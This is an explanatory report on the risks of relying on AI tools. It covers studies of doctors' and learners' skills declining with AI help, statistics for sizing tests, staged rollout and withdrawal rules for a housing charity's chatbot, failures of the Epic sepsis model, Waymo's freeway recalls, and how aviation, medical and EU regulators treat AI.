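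During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 doctors at four Polish clinics that introduced AI in late 2021. The AI marked suspicious growths on the screen but was switched on only on certain days. The researchers compared the examinations these doctors did without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those they did without it in the three months after.

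| Unaided examinations | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Number of examinations | 795 | 648 |
| Share in which the doctor found an adenoma or cancer | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Advanced adenomas found per examination | 0.062 | 0.063 |
| Examinations in which the doctor found cancer | 6 | 8 |

The detection rate fell by six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), so chance is an unlikely explanation. But other things changed at the same time, and because all 19 doctors got the AI, the study has no comparison group to show what would have happened without it.

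Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. The clinics carried out 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. The later patients were slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which should raise it. Adjusting for age and sex barely changed the result. But the researchers could not adjust for differences they had not recorded, and they didn't know why 37% of the patients had come for the examination.

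Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, says in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the extra work may have left doctors rushed or tired. Zhou (2025) adds in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the study did not record how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel as they withdrew the camera. Doctors who hurried would find fewer adenomas even if they had lost no skill.

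On days with AI, the detection rate was 25.3%, lower than the 28.4% the doctors had managed alone before the AI arrived, although this difference could be chance. A trial of the same device had found that it raised detection by about 20%, which would have taken the rate from 28.4% to about 34%. Either the doctors had become less thorough even when the AI was on, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find.

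Five of the 19 doctors, all women, accounted for most of the fall. Their detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. If each group had kept its earlier rate, the women would have found adenomas in about 26 more patients and the men in about 13 more. Part of the drop could be because doctors with an unusually high rate in one period tend to have a more ordinary one in the next, even if nothing else changes.

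The unchanged number of advanced adenomas is reassuring, since these are the most dangerous, but it is weak evidence that nothing was wrong. Doctors found only about 90 in total, and the confidence interval allows for a rise or fall of about half. Advanced growths also tend to be larger, so a less careful doctor might still see them.

Even if the AI did cause the fall, the doctors may have lost concentration rather than skill. Osmani doubts that people with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose real ability in three months. Budzyń and colleagues refer to deskilling in their title, but they explain the fall by saying that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated, focused and responsible without it. A doctor who has stopped concentrating could probably recover much faster than one who no longer recognises an adenoma.

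#### Contrary findings

A three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues found no such decline, and doctors' detection rates kept improving even when they were not using AI. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter in the journal Endoscopy, accepts those rates but warns that, in the same data, doctors found larger adenomas significantly more often without AI, and invasive cancer more than twice as often. The letter suggests that AI may distract doctors by drawing their attention to trivial growths.

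The Japanese study was observational too, so differences between patients could explain some of this. But the letter raises a good point about measurement. A doctor's detection rate predicts later cancers, probably because it reflects how carefully the doctor looks. If AI adds mostly tiny growths to the count, the rate can rise without making patients safer. A test of skill should therefore count dangerous findings separately, even though they are rarer and so require a larger sample.

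#### How many examinations a test needs

Suppose a clinic wants to know whether its doctors' unaided detection rate has fallen from p₁ to p₂. The number of examinations it needs in each period is about

7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)².

The 7.85 comes from two conventional choices. The clinic accepts a 5% risk of seeing a change where there is none, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real change of the stated size (the test's "power").

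| Fall in the detection rate | Examinations needed in each period |
|---|---|
| From 28.4% to 22.4% | About 820 |
| From 28.4% to 25.4% | About 3,400 |

With 795 examinations in one group and 648 in the other, the Polish study had about a 75% chance of detecting a six-point fall, but only about a 25% chance of detecting a three-point one. A measured fall had to be at least about 4.6 points to be statistically significant, so if the true fall was three points, any significant result would have overstated it.

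Clinic records contain too few unaided examinations per doctor to show whether a particular doctor has lost skill. The Polish doctors averaged about 42 each before the AI was introduced and 34 afterwards. A clinic could instead show every doctor the same recorded examinations, in which experts have already marked the adenomas. Because every doctor would see the same patients, fewer examinations would be needed. But doctors who know they are being tested will concentrate, so the test would measure their ability rather than their usual performance.

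A health service could test whether using AI weakens doctors' unaided skills by introducing it first at randomly chosen clinics. It could then compare the unaided work of doctors at those clinics with that of doctors at the other clinics over the same months. Budzyń and colleagues also called for randomised trials.

### People who never learn the skill

Researchers can run better experiments on learning because they can start with beginners at the same level and randomly choose who gets the AI. Anthropic did this with 52 mostly junior software engineers. They completed two coding tasks using Trio, a Python library none of them had used before, and then took a 14-question quiz, according to DevClass (2026). All of them could search the web and read instructions, and half could also use an AI assistant.

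Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, reports that the engineers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%. The gap is 17 percentage points, so the engineers with AI scored about a quarter lower, not 17% lower as some headlines said. They did especially badly on questions about finding errors in code, the skill they would need to supervise an AI that writes it. They also did not finish significantly faster.

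How the engineers used the AI seemed to matter a great deal. Those who asked it to explain concepts scored 65% or higher, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Study* (2026). But the engineers chose how to use it, and those who asked good questions might have learned more anyway.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Bastani and colleagues gave high-school mathematics students different kinds of AI help. Students who practised with GPT-4 did worse once they had to work alone, but a version that guided them through the problems avoided some of the harm. Because the researchers decided which version each student got, this is better evidence that the type of help matters than if the students had chosen for themselves.

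AI can also help people learn. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that students who studied with AI did better on a later test without it. Studying without AI raised scores by about one standard deviation, and studying with AI raised them by roughly a quarter of a standard deviation more. Some of the gain remained a week later. The students who used AI did not feel they knew more, which is another reason to test people rather than ask them.

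*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review of such experiments, reports that the gains were concentrated among students who had asked the AI to explain concepts. Those who had it write text for them lost their advantage once the AI was removed. Like Anthropic's engineers, these students chose how to use the AI, so the difference may reflect who they were, but the mathematics experiment supports the same conclusion. Beginners therefore probably learn more from AI that explains than from AI that does the work.

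The longer-term evidence is only observational. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete. Users whose practice looked more like AI use improved more slowly, except for those linked to the teams in two major international programming competitions. These competitors may have used AI to supplement their practice rather than replace it. An employer would see little difference between the two kinds of user in work they did with AI, so it would have to test them without AI to tell them apart.

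### People who stop trying

Liu and colleagues ran three experiments in which adults recruited online solved problems, some with help from GPT-5. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone the same three problems to solve alone.

| | Solved, after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
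| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but someone who couldn't do fractions could solve three with the AI's help. This removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it, so the group without AI was left stronger. The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone before anyone used the AI. People who had used the AI still solved fewer problems, but the difference in skipping was small enough that it could be due to chance.

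A quarter of an hour is too short to forget fractions, so the gap isn't skill loss in the usual sense. The people without AI had just done 11 more problems by themselves and were better warmed up. Those who had used AI may also have been less willing to make an effort, and their pay was the same however many problems they skipped or got right. Repeating the experiment with a payment for each correct answer would help to show how much of the gap was due to effort.

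As in Anthropic's trial, people who asked the AI for answers did worst, solving 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who asked for hints. But people who had the AI and said they didn't use it solved 89%, well above the 77% for people who never had it. Both groups had worked without the AI, so the gap probably reflects who chose to ignore it. Self-selection could also explain part of the difference between people who asked for answers and those who asked for hints.

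These sessions were short, and Liu and colleagues tested people immediately afterwards, so nobody knows whether the effect lasts until the next day or builds up over years. Employers can learn little about what someone can do alone from good work done with AI. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study using logic puzzles, people's scores with AI consistently overestimated how well they did after it was taken away.

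### When a lost skill matters

In 2018, Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues published a study of accountants who had relied on a non-AI automated system for more than a decade. When the accountants lost the system, they found that they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks, Lenharo reports.

One response is that losing a skill doesn't matter if the system does the job better and is always there. Few people mind that shopkeepers can no longer add up a long column of prices in their heads. Keeping up every old skill would take time people could use to learn something more valuable. Allan Tucker, a professor of AI, made a version of this argument to the Science Media Centre when discussing the colonoscopy study: "who cares if more cancer is identified". But he added that an AI with a consistent flaw could make the same mistake on a massive scale if nobody supervised it.

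The first part of the argument depends on how much better the system is. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients with AI and 36.7% without it, a gain of eight points. Suppose unaided detection really does fall by six points. A clinic that has AI for a share a of its examinations then comes out ahead if

8 × a > 6 × (1 − a),

which is true when a is above 43%. A clinic that uses AI nearly all the time would gain far more than it lost. In the Polish clinics, however, the detection rate was lower than before even with AI, so using it more often would not have brought the clinics back to where they started. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that some trials overstate the benefit of AI, because the doctors in them had lost some of their unaided ability by using AI on other days. Zhou replies that this is hard to judge without knowing which doctors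 in each trial had used it.

An AI system may not always be available. Catherine Menon, a computer scientist who also commented on the study, mentions cyberattacks and compromised IT systems as possible causes. A supplier can raise its prices or withdraw a product. How much this matters depends on whether the work can wait. A clinic can postpone most colonoscopies for a day, but the crew of Air France 447 had less than a minute to respond.

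People may also need a skill while the system is working. For example, a caseworker who has forgotten the rules on deposits can't spot a draft that gets them wrong. Some skills are also a step towards others. Liu and colleagues point out that a student who never masters fractions will struggle with algebra, even though a calculator can do the fractions.

People can therefore safely lose a skill if the system performs it reliably, the work can wait during an outage, and they don't need the skill to check the system or to learn something else. Mental arithmetic in a shop and formatting a letter at the housing charity meet these conditions, but knowing the deadline for challenging an eviction does not.

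### Measuring skills and rehearsing an outage

The housing charity should start by listing the skills its caseworkers must keep. A short list is better, since each skill will take time to test and practise. It might include recognising an urgent email, knowing the main rules on repairs and deposits, and finding the relevant law without the chatbot.

The best time to take a baseline is before the launch, when every reply is unaided and the only extra work is for an expert to mark a sample. The formula for colonoscopies works here too. If caseworkers give wrong advice in 5% of their replies, the charity needs to mark about 430 replies before the launch and 430 later to have an 80% chance of noticing a rise to 10%. Marking each set takes about 50 hours, at seven minutes a reply. If the charity sends 10,000 replies a year and has caseworkers answer one in 20 before seeing the draft, it will collect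 500 unaided answers in the first year.

Emails may become harder over that year, for example because the law changes. The charity can allow for this with a fixed test of old emails. It divides them into two sets, gives set A to half the caseworkers and set B to the rest, and swaps the sets a year later. Nobody sees the same email twice, and any difference in difficulty between the sets cancels out. If the law has changed, the charity should leave out the emails that the change affects.

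The fixed test also helps to separate skill from effort, provided that caseworkers have enough time and know that the result matters. If they do as well as before on the test but their everyday answers, written before they see the draft, have got worse, they probably still have the skill and aren't using it. More training would then be a waste of money. The charity might do better to ask whether they have too many emails, or whether they think anyone reads those answers.

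New caseworkers have no earlier score to compare with. A large organisation could choose some at random to work without the chatbot for their first few months, then give all the new caseworkers the same test. A small charity hires too few people for that and has to rely on experiments done elsewhere. Those experiments suggest that beginners can ask the chatbot to explain a rule but should write the reply themselves.

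Nobody knows how much unaided practice people need. Yuichi Mori, a co-author of the colonoscopy study, told Lenharo that there is no established solution to deskilling. The FAA's warning about quotas applies here too, so the charity should start with a modest amount, such as one morning a fortnight, and adjust it based on the test results. Rusty skills can come back quickly. RASG-PA cites a 2011 analysis in which pilots regained up to 75% of their proficiency after as little as five minutes of practice. This is more encouraging for the charity than for pilots, because a caseworker can warm up on a few easy emails.

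Practice should not make tenants worse off. If the chatbot's drafts are better than the caseworkers' own replies, it can write a draft on practice mornings that stays hidden until the caseworker has finished. The caseworker then compares the two before sending anything. Managers should expect fewer replies on those mornings and not hold this against staff, who will otherwise find reasons to skip the practice, as some pilots do.

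The charity should also switch the chatbot off for a day, which would test more than the staff's skill. If a reply takes seven minutes with the chatbot and 21 without it, the same staff can answer only a third as many emails, however skilled they are. Somebody has to decide which emails come first and how to tell the other tenants they will have to wait. Staff may also discover that the only up-to-date copy of a template is inside the chatbot.

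It makes sense to announce the date of the first rehearsal but not of later ones, because real outages come without warning. Some rehearsals should simulate confusing failures rather than a clean shutdown. The autopilot of Air France 447 disconnected while the instruments were giving contradictory readings, and the crew had to work out what had failed before they could choose the right procedure. The charity could tell caseworkers mid-morning that the chatbot has been using last year's deposit rules since Monday, then see whether they can find and correct the affected replies.

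The charity should record how many urgent emails got a correct answer in time. If too many did not, it may have to employ more caseworkers than it needs on a normal day, or arrange for another charity to help during an outage. Either would use up some of the money it hoped to save with the chatbot.

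## Introducing the system in stages and deciding when to withdraw it

Even after this testing, the housing charity shouldn't switch its chatbot on for every caseworker at once. Ordinary work differs from a test in ways nobody foresees, and mistakes in real replies can harm tenants. It is safer to give the chatbot more freedom in steps, using the evidence from each step to decide whether to take the next.

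The charity would begin with a silent trial, in which the chatbot drafts a reply to every real email but caseworkers still write their own. An expert grades the drafts afterwards. In the next stage, caseworkers use the drafts and check every one. Later they check a random sample, and finally only the drafts that the chatbot or a fixed rule flags as doubtful.

| Stage | Evidence needed to move on | What keeps the old way available |
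|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | The drafts are good enough, given how many errors caseworkers catch | Caseworkers still write every reply |
| Every draft checked | Caseworkers catch planted errors in ordinary weeks, and final replies beat the comparator | Regular unaided practice |
| Random sample checked | The chatbot meets the limits with little help, and its doubtful marks pick out most of its errors | Enough trained staff to resume full checking the next day |
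| Exceptions checked | No further stage, but an expert goes on reading a few unmarked drafts | Rehearsed outages |

Someone who gains nothing from a quick launch, such as a trustee, should decide whether to move forward, rather than the manager who bought the chatbot. Moving back should be much easier. Any caseworker who sees a dangerous draft should be able to pause the chatbot without having to persuade anyone first.

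The chatbot must be more accurate if caseworkers check fewer of its drafts. The charity accepts that 1 reply in 500 may contain advice that costs a tenant money. Suppose caseworkers catch 80% of such errors in the drafts they check.

| What caseworkers check | Share of all errors caught | Highest error rate the chatbot may have | Faultless drafts needed to show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every draft | 80% | 1 in 100 | 299 |
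| One draft in five, at random | 16% | 1 in 420 | About 1,260 |
| Marked drafts, if they contain 70% of the errors | 56% | 1 in 220 | About 660 |
| Marked drafts, if they contain 10% of the errors | 8% | 1 in 460 | About 1,380 |

Checking the drafts the chatbot marks can therefore be safer than checking a random sample, but only if those drafts contain most of its errors. The charity can find out whether they do by checking a random sample. Serious errors will be rare by then, so the charity may have to judge the marks partly on how well they pick out smaller mistakes.

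California requires a similar progression for driverless cars. Under rules described in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company tests with a safety driver, then without one, and only then applies to carry the public. Each testing phase for ordinary cars must cover at least 50,000 miles. By the rule of three, driving 50,000 miles without an injury crash would show only that the injury-crash rate is below 60 per million miles, about 16 times Waymo's estimate for human drivers. Testing over that distance can expose gross faults, but the argument for safety must rest mostly on the safety case that the rules also require.

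### What a silent trial can find

Doctors at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children had an AI model that used ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney had a blockage. In 2022, Jethro Kwong and colleagues described running it silently on new patients, with its predictions hidden from the clinicians.

They measured the model by its AUC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and a coin toss has an AUC of 0.5. The model's AUC was 0.90 in development and 0.50 in the silent trial.

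The new patients differed in age and in which kidney was blocked, and the format of the images had changed. The team decided to correct these problems and repeat the silent trial before going further. The revised model scored between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of patients. If the hospital had skipped the silent trial, doctors would have received useless predictions from a model that had scored well in development.

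A silent trial can't show how people will respond to the output, since they never see it. It also works badly for conversations. If a chatbot would have asked a tenant a different question from the one the caseworker asked, nobody knows how the tenant would have replied. The charity can judge the chatbot's first message in a silent trial, but needs supervised use to judge the rest.

### The Epic sepsis model

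Many US hospitals use Epic's medical-records software. Epic also offered them a model that used patients' records to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model before independent researchers published a large test of it.

That test came in 2021, when Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays.

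| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model gave an alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| Model gave no alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Epic's sepsis model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, and 88% of its alerts were for patients who didn't have it. Its AUC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Only 183 of the correct alerts were for patients whose doctors had not given antibiotics promptly. A hospital acting on every alert would have had to assess about 38 patients to find each of these patients.

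Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model as a hospital should before using it. Tuning might well have helped, and one hospital system can't represent hundreds. But if the model needed local tuning, each hospital also needed to test locally whether the tuning had worked.

In 2022 the news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled its sepsis model. The company changed the data the model used and the definition of when sepsis begins, and advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients' data before using it.

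A later Michigan study of the original model, published in 2024, showed why timing matters in such a test. The AUC was 0.87 when the researchers used predictions from the whole hospital stay. It fell to 0.62 when they used only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53 when they used only those made before a doctor ordered a blood culture. Much of the model's apparent accuracy seems to have come from signs that doctors already suspected an infection. A hospital running a silent trial of any warning system should therefore record when each alert would have appeared and when staff first acted on their own.

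### Setting the withdrawal rule before the launch

Once a system is in use, people find reasons to keep it. Staff have reorganised their work around it, the manager has praised it to the board, and someone has an explanation for every bad week. An organisation should therefore decide before launch how many errors it will accept before acting, what it will do then, and what it would need to see before trying again.

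Suppose an office handles 500 cases a week, checks all of them and accepts an error rate of 1%. It expects five errors a week, but the number will vary by luck. If errors are rare and independent, the chance of exactly k errors when the average is m is close to

e⁻ᵐ × mᵏ ÷ k!

With m = 5, the probabilities for k from 0 to 10 add up to 98.6%, so 11 or more errors would occur by chance in about 1.4% of weeks.

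| True error rate | Errors expected per week | Chance of 11 or more in a week |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | 1.4% |
| 1.5% | 7.5 | 14% |
| 2% | 10 | 42% |
| 3% | 15 | 88% |

Scrapping the system after one such week would be too hasty, because even if the error rate stayed at 1%, there would be about an even chance of at least one week with 11 errors in a year. A better rule is to investigate and stop any new use after the first such week, and withdraw the system if another follows within seven weeks. The chance of a second such week in that time is 9% at a true error rate of 1%, and 98% at a rate of 2%.

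A slow decline is hard to see in weekly counts, so the office should also total the errors each quarter. It expects 65 errors over 13 weeks, and if the error rate has not changed, the total will reach 84 by chance in a little over 1% of quarters. If the true rate had risen to 1.5%, the total would reach 84 in about 92% of quarters. Waiting for a single week with 11 or more errors would reveal the same rise in 85% of quarters, but would also give a false alarm in 16% of quarters when the rate had not changed.

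Charts like this suit common errors that can be corrected. The charity's limit for advice that makes a tenant lose their home is one in 50,000 replies, and it should not wait for a run of such cases before acting. One case should be enough to pause the chatbot on that subject until somebody knows why it happened.

### Why the chart can look better than the truth

The chart counts errors that somebody finds and reports. Suppose that over six months the system gets twice as bad while the office checks less.

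| Average week | At launch | Six months later |
|---|---|---|
| Errors made | 5 | 10 |
| Share of cases checked | 100% | 50% |
| Share of errors recognised on checking | 90% | 70% |
| Share of recognised errors reported | 90% | 80% |
| Errors on the chart | 4.05 | 2.8 |

The chart has improved by almost a third. A manager who looked only at it might decide that the office could check even less.

Staff may not report errors because correcting a draft takes a minute while filling in a form takes five, or because a manager treats each report as a complaint about a favourite project. The charity could avoid much of this problem by having the software save every draft alongside the reply the caseworker sent. Someone could then review the large differences without relying on reports.

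The alarm level also has to change with the amount of checking. If the office checks 100 of its 500 weekly cases and recognises 80% of the errors in them, it should expect 0.8 errors on the chart at the accepted rate. A system would have to be far worse than accepted to reach 11, the alarm level for full checking. Four would be a suitable level, since chance alone would produce four or more errors in about 0.9% of weeks. If the office returns to checking every case after an alarm, it has to restore the higher level at the same time, because the count will jump even if the system is no worse.

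The office can use its results from planted errors to correct the chart. In the last column of the table, dividing 2.8 by 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8 gives the true figure of 10. The correction is only as accurate as those three shares, which are estimates, so an expert should also read a small random sample of finished cases every week.

### Which tests to repeat after an update

Suppose one version of the charity's chatbot has written 5,000 drafts without a costly error, and the supplier replaces it with a version that has written 300 without one. Based on those 300 drafts alone, the new version's rate of costly errors could be as high as 1%. Combining the two records would lower that limit to 0.06%, but this assumes the new version is at least as good as the old one, which is what the charity needs to find out.

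A quick way to compare the two versions is to run both on the same 1,000 old emails. Even if each gets ten wrong, they may still be ten different emails, in which case the update has fixed ten errors and introduced ten new ones. Caseworkers who have learned where the old version tends to make mistakes would then be looking in the wrong places.

A changed setting can matter as much as a new model. For example, an instruction to write shorter replies might cause the system to leave out the tenant's deadline. Which tests to repeat depends on what has changed.

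| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model version | Fixed set of old cases, severe-failure tests and a short silent trial, then planted errors once staff use it |
| New instructions or source documents | The subjects affected, plus a sample of the others |
| New permissions or tools | Sandbox tests of the harm it could do |
| New users or a heavier workload | Planted errors, and tests of people and AI together |
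| New kinds of case | A silent trial on those cases |

None of this is possible if the supplier changes the model without telling anyone. The American Medical Association's *AI Tool Evaluation Guide* (2025) advises doctors to find out who is accountable for monitoring the tool, and whether the vendor has a defined process for communicating updates and having the medical organisation review and approve them. The charity should ask its supplier for the same, and for the right to go back to the previous version while it tests the new one.

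Repairs also need testing, because installing an update is not evidence that the problem has gone. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its driverless taxis because some that had stopped for a school bus set off again while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). All the affected cars had already received new software. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the regulator opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether that update had failed. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix. That alone doesn't prove the fix was useless, because a larger fleet meets more school buses.

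### Waymo's withdrawal from freeways

Waymo offered freeway rides in only five of its 13 operating areas: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). It has now withdrawn from freeways twice in one year while its cars kept driving on city streets.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) contains Waymo's account of why it twice restricted freeway driving. In April 2026, six Waymos in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into planned construction zones. The company's Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving until Waymo had improved how the fleet learned about and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered closed lanes by driving between the cones. The next day, the committee restricted freeway driving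 again until Waymo had found and dealt with the causes.

Waymo concluded that the software had sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone and sometimes given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. On 8 June its Safety Board decided to recall 3,871 vehicles. The company updated them all between 16 and 29 June and began to resume freeway driving on 25 June. In late July, Holt (2026) reported the return in *Waymos Are Starting To Run On Freeways Again*.

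Waymo's cars started entering closed lanes again in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the company's next recall documents list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. On 5 November, three cars entered a closed stretch of Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo on Interstate 280 tried to overtake highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

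This time the state acted first, when California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) amended Waymo's permit on 11 November to bar it from freeways (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The department called the driverless freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety" and said that earlier corrections had not stopped the incursions. Its order applied only in California, but Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets too (Claims Journal, *Waymo Halts Freeway Rides After Crackdown by California DMV*, 2026).

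Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and pointed out that none had caused a collision or an injury. It also cites its crash record, but that record covers surface streets and provides little evidence about closed freeway lanes. The DMV was justified in acting before anyone was hurt, because workers on foot in a closed lane rely on traffic staying out of it, and several might die before injuries became common enough to count.

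It is harder to tell whether the June update helped. There were 13 reported incursions in April and May and 11 in about six weeks to 9 November, but nobody can compare the rates without knowing how many closures the cars met in each period. The update may have reduced the problem without coming close to solving it.

On 19 November, Waymo filed two more recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles, apparently its whole fleet. One concerned officers directing traffic by hand, and followed a collision in which a Waymo had obeyed an officer who was then temporarily blocked from view. Waymo had finished updating the software to fix this on 6 November. The other concerned closed freeway lanes. At the end of November, Waymo was still working on a repair, and it is keeping its cars off freeways until it has one. It had responded similarly in April, changing its operations on the same day that one of its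 cars ran into trouble on a flooded road, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*.

Waymo's city rides continue. It is still testing on freeways, but with trained specialists behind the wheel, so freeway driving has in effect gone back to an earlier stage. Potter reports that the DMV has given no timeline for reopening freeways to the driverless system, and first wants proof that the system can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

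Miles driven would be a poor measure of that proof, because a car can drive a long way without meeting a closure. If the DMV wanted to be confident that the cars enter a closed lane in fewer than one in 1,000 encounters with closures, Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters in which no car entered one. Those encounters would have to include ramp signs, cones and rolling roadblocks, because the cars have failed at all three.

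## What regulators require before a system is relied on

California could bar Waymo from its freeways because the company needs a state permit to run cars with nobody at the wheel. Most AI systems need no such permission, and the housing charity could start using its chatbot without asking a regulator. Where regulators are involved, their demands differ greatly.

| | Approval before use? | Who supplies the evidence? | Must anyone test people with the system? | What happens after an update? |
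|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airliners | Yes | Manufacturer | Yes, with pilots | The change needs approval |
| Medical AI in the US | Usually, with exemptions | Manufacturer | Sometimes | Major changes need a new application, unless an agreed plan covers them |
| Cars under US federal rules | No | Manufacturer | No | No approval, but defects lead to recalls |
| Driverless cars in California | Yes | Company applying for the permit | No general test of how well safety drivers catch failures | New driving conditions need a new or amended permit |
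| High-risk AI under the EU AI Act | Mostly self-assessment | Developer | Oversight must be effective, but the Act specifies no test | Substantial changes need a new assessment |

### Aircraft certification

An airline can't carry passengers in a new type of airliner until a regulator has certified the design. The manufacturer must supply the evidence, so EASA could turn down flights with one pilot at the controls without first showing that they were dangerous. Manufacturers also have pilots test the cockpit in simulators and in flight, and airlines must check their pilots' skills regularly.

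Even tests with pilots can leave out the fault that later leads to a crash. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after a faulty sensor on each triggered software that pushed the nose down. Boeing had tested how pilots responded when the software activated by mistake. But the NTSB found that Boeing had not simulated the sensor fault itself, so the test pilots did not face the other alarms the fault would set off. The crews on the two flights did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

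Machine learning is hard to fit into this system. Engineers normally trace aircraft software back to written requirements, but nobody can write a requirement for each of the millions of numbers in a neural network. In its 2024 guidance, EASA therefore asks developers to define the conditions in which the AI will operate, show that the training data represent them, and test the trained model on separate data. The guidance covers AI that assists people or works alongside them; EASA left more independent systems for later. EASA has since begun turning this guidance into formal rules.

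The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI distinguishes systems that stop learning before they enter service from those that keep learning in use. Regulators can approve each version of the first kind much as they approve other software. An aircraft system that kept learning in use would soon differ from the version the regulator had approved.

### Medical AI in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears most AI medical devices by comparing them with earlier ones. The manufacturer must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on sale. Both must have the same intended use, and technical differences must not raise different questions of safety or make the new device less safe or effective. Devices without a suitable predicate go through other routes, and the riskiest generally need clinical evidence of their own.

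Comparing a new device with a predicate, a similar device already on the market, saves manufacturers from proving the same things repeatedly, but it doesn't compare the device with the care patients get now. The predicate may itself have reached the market through comparison with an older device. Suppose the FDA accepted each new device if the share of cancers it found was no more than two percentage points below its predicate's. After five such steps, a device could be ten points below the original even though every device had passed its comparison. A steady decline is unlikely because competition pushes manufacturers to improve their products, but a hospital should still compare a cleared device with its own doctors.

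For some software that marks suspicious areas on scans, the FDA expects a study of how well radiologists read the scans with the software's help. For other products, the manufacturer may only have to test the algorithm on stored cases. Such a test would not have shown that the nurses' judgement got worse when an AI misled them.

#### Agreeing on updates in advance

A manufacturer normally has to apply again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), it can instead describe its planned changes in the original application, along with how it will test them and what risks they might bring. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*,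 2025). Changes outside the plan may still need a new application.

For example, a plan might let a company retrain its software on scans from more hospitals, provided that the new version still finds 95% of the cancers in a fixed set of test scans. Using the software on children would fall outside the plan. Such a plan gets improvements to patients sooner, but it needs a good test. A company that checks 20 versions against the same scans may end up choosing one that happens to suit them, so it should set aside some cases that it has never used. Hospitals also need to know about each update so they can repeat their own tests.

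#### Software that escapes review

Some software that advises doctors needs no FDA clearance because Congress excluded it from the legal definition of a medical device in 2016. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets this exemption. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). Other software qualifies only if its developer intends doctors to be able to review the basis for each recommendation themselves, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

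The FDA relaxed its guidance on clinical decision support software in January 2026. Critics of the previous version, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, had argued that it imposed unnecessary conditions and held back useful tools, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The FDA now intends not to enforce its device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, as long as only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other conditions. The FDA has not defined "clinically appropriate", according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026).

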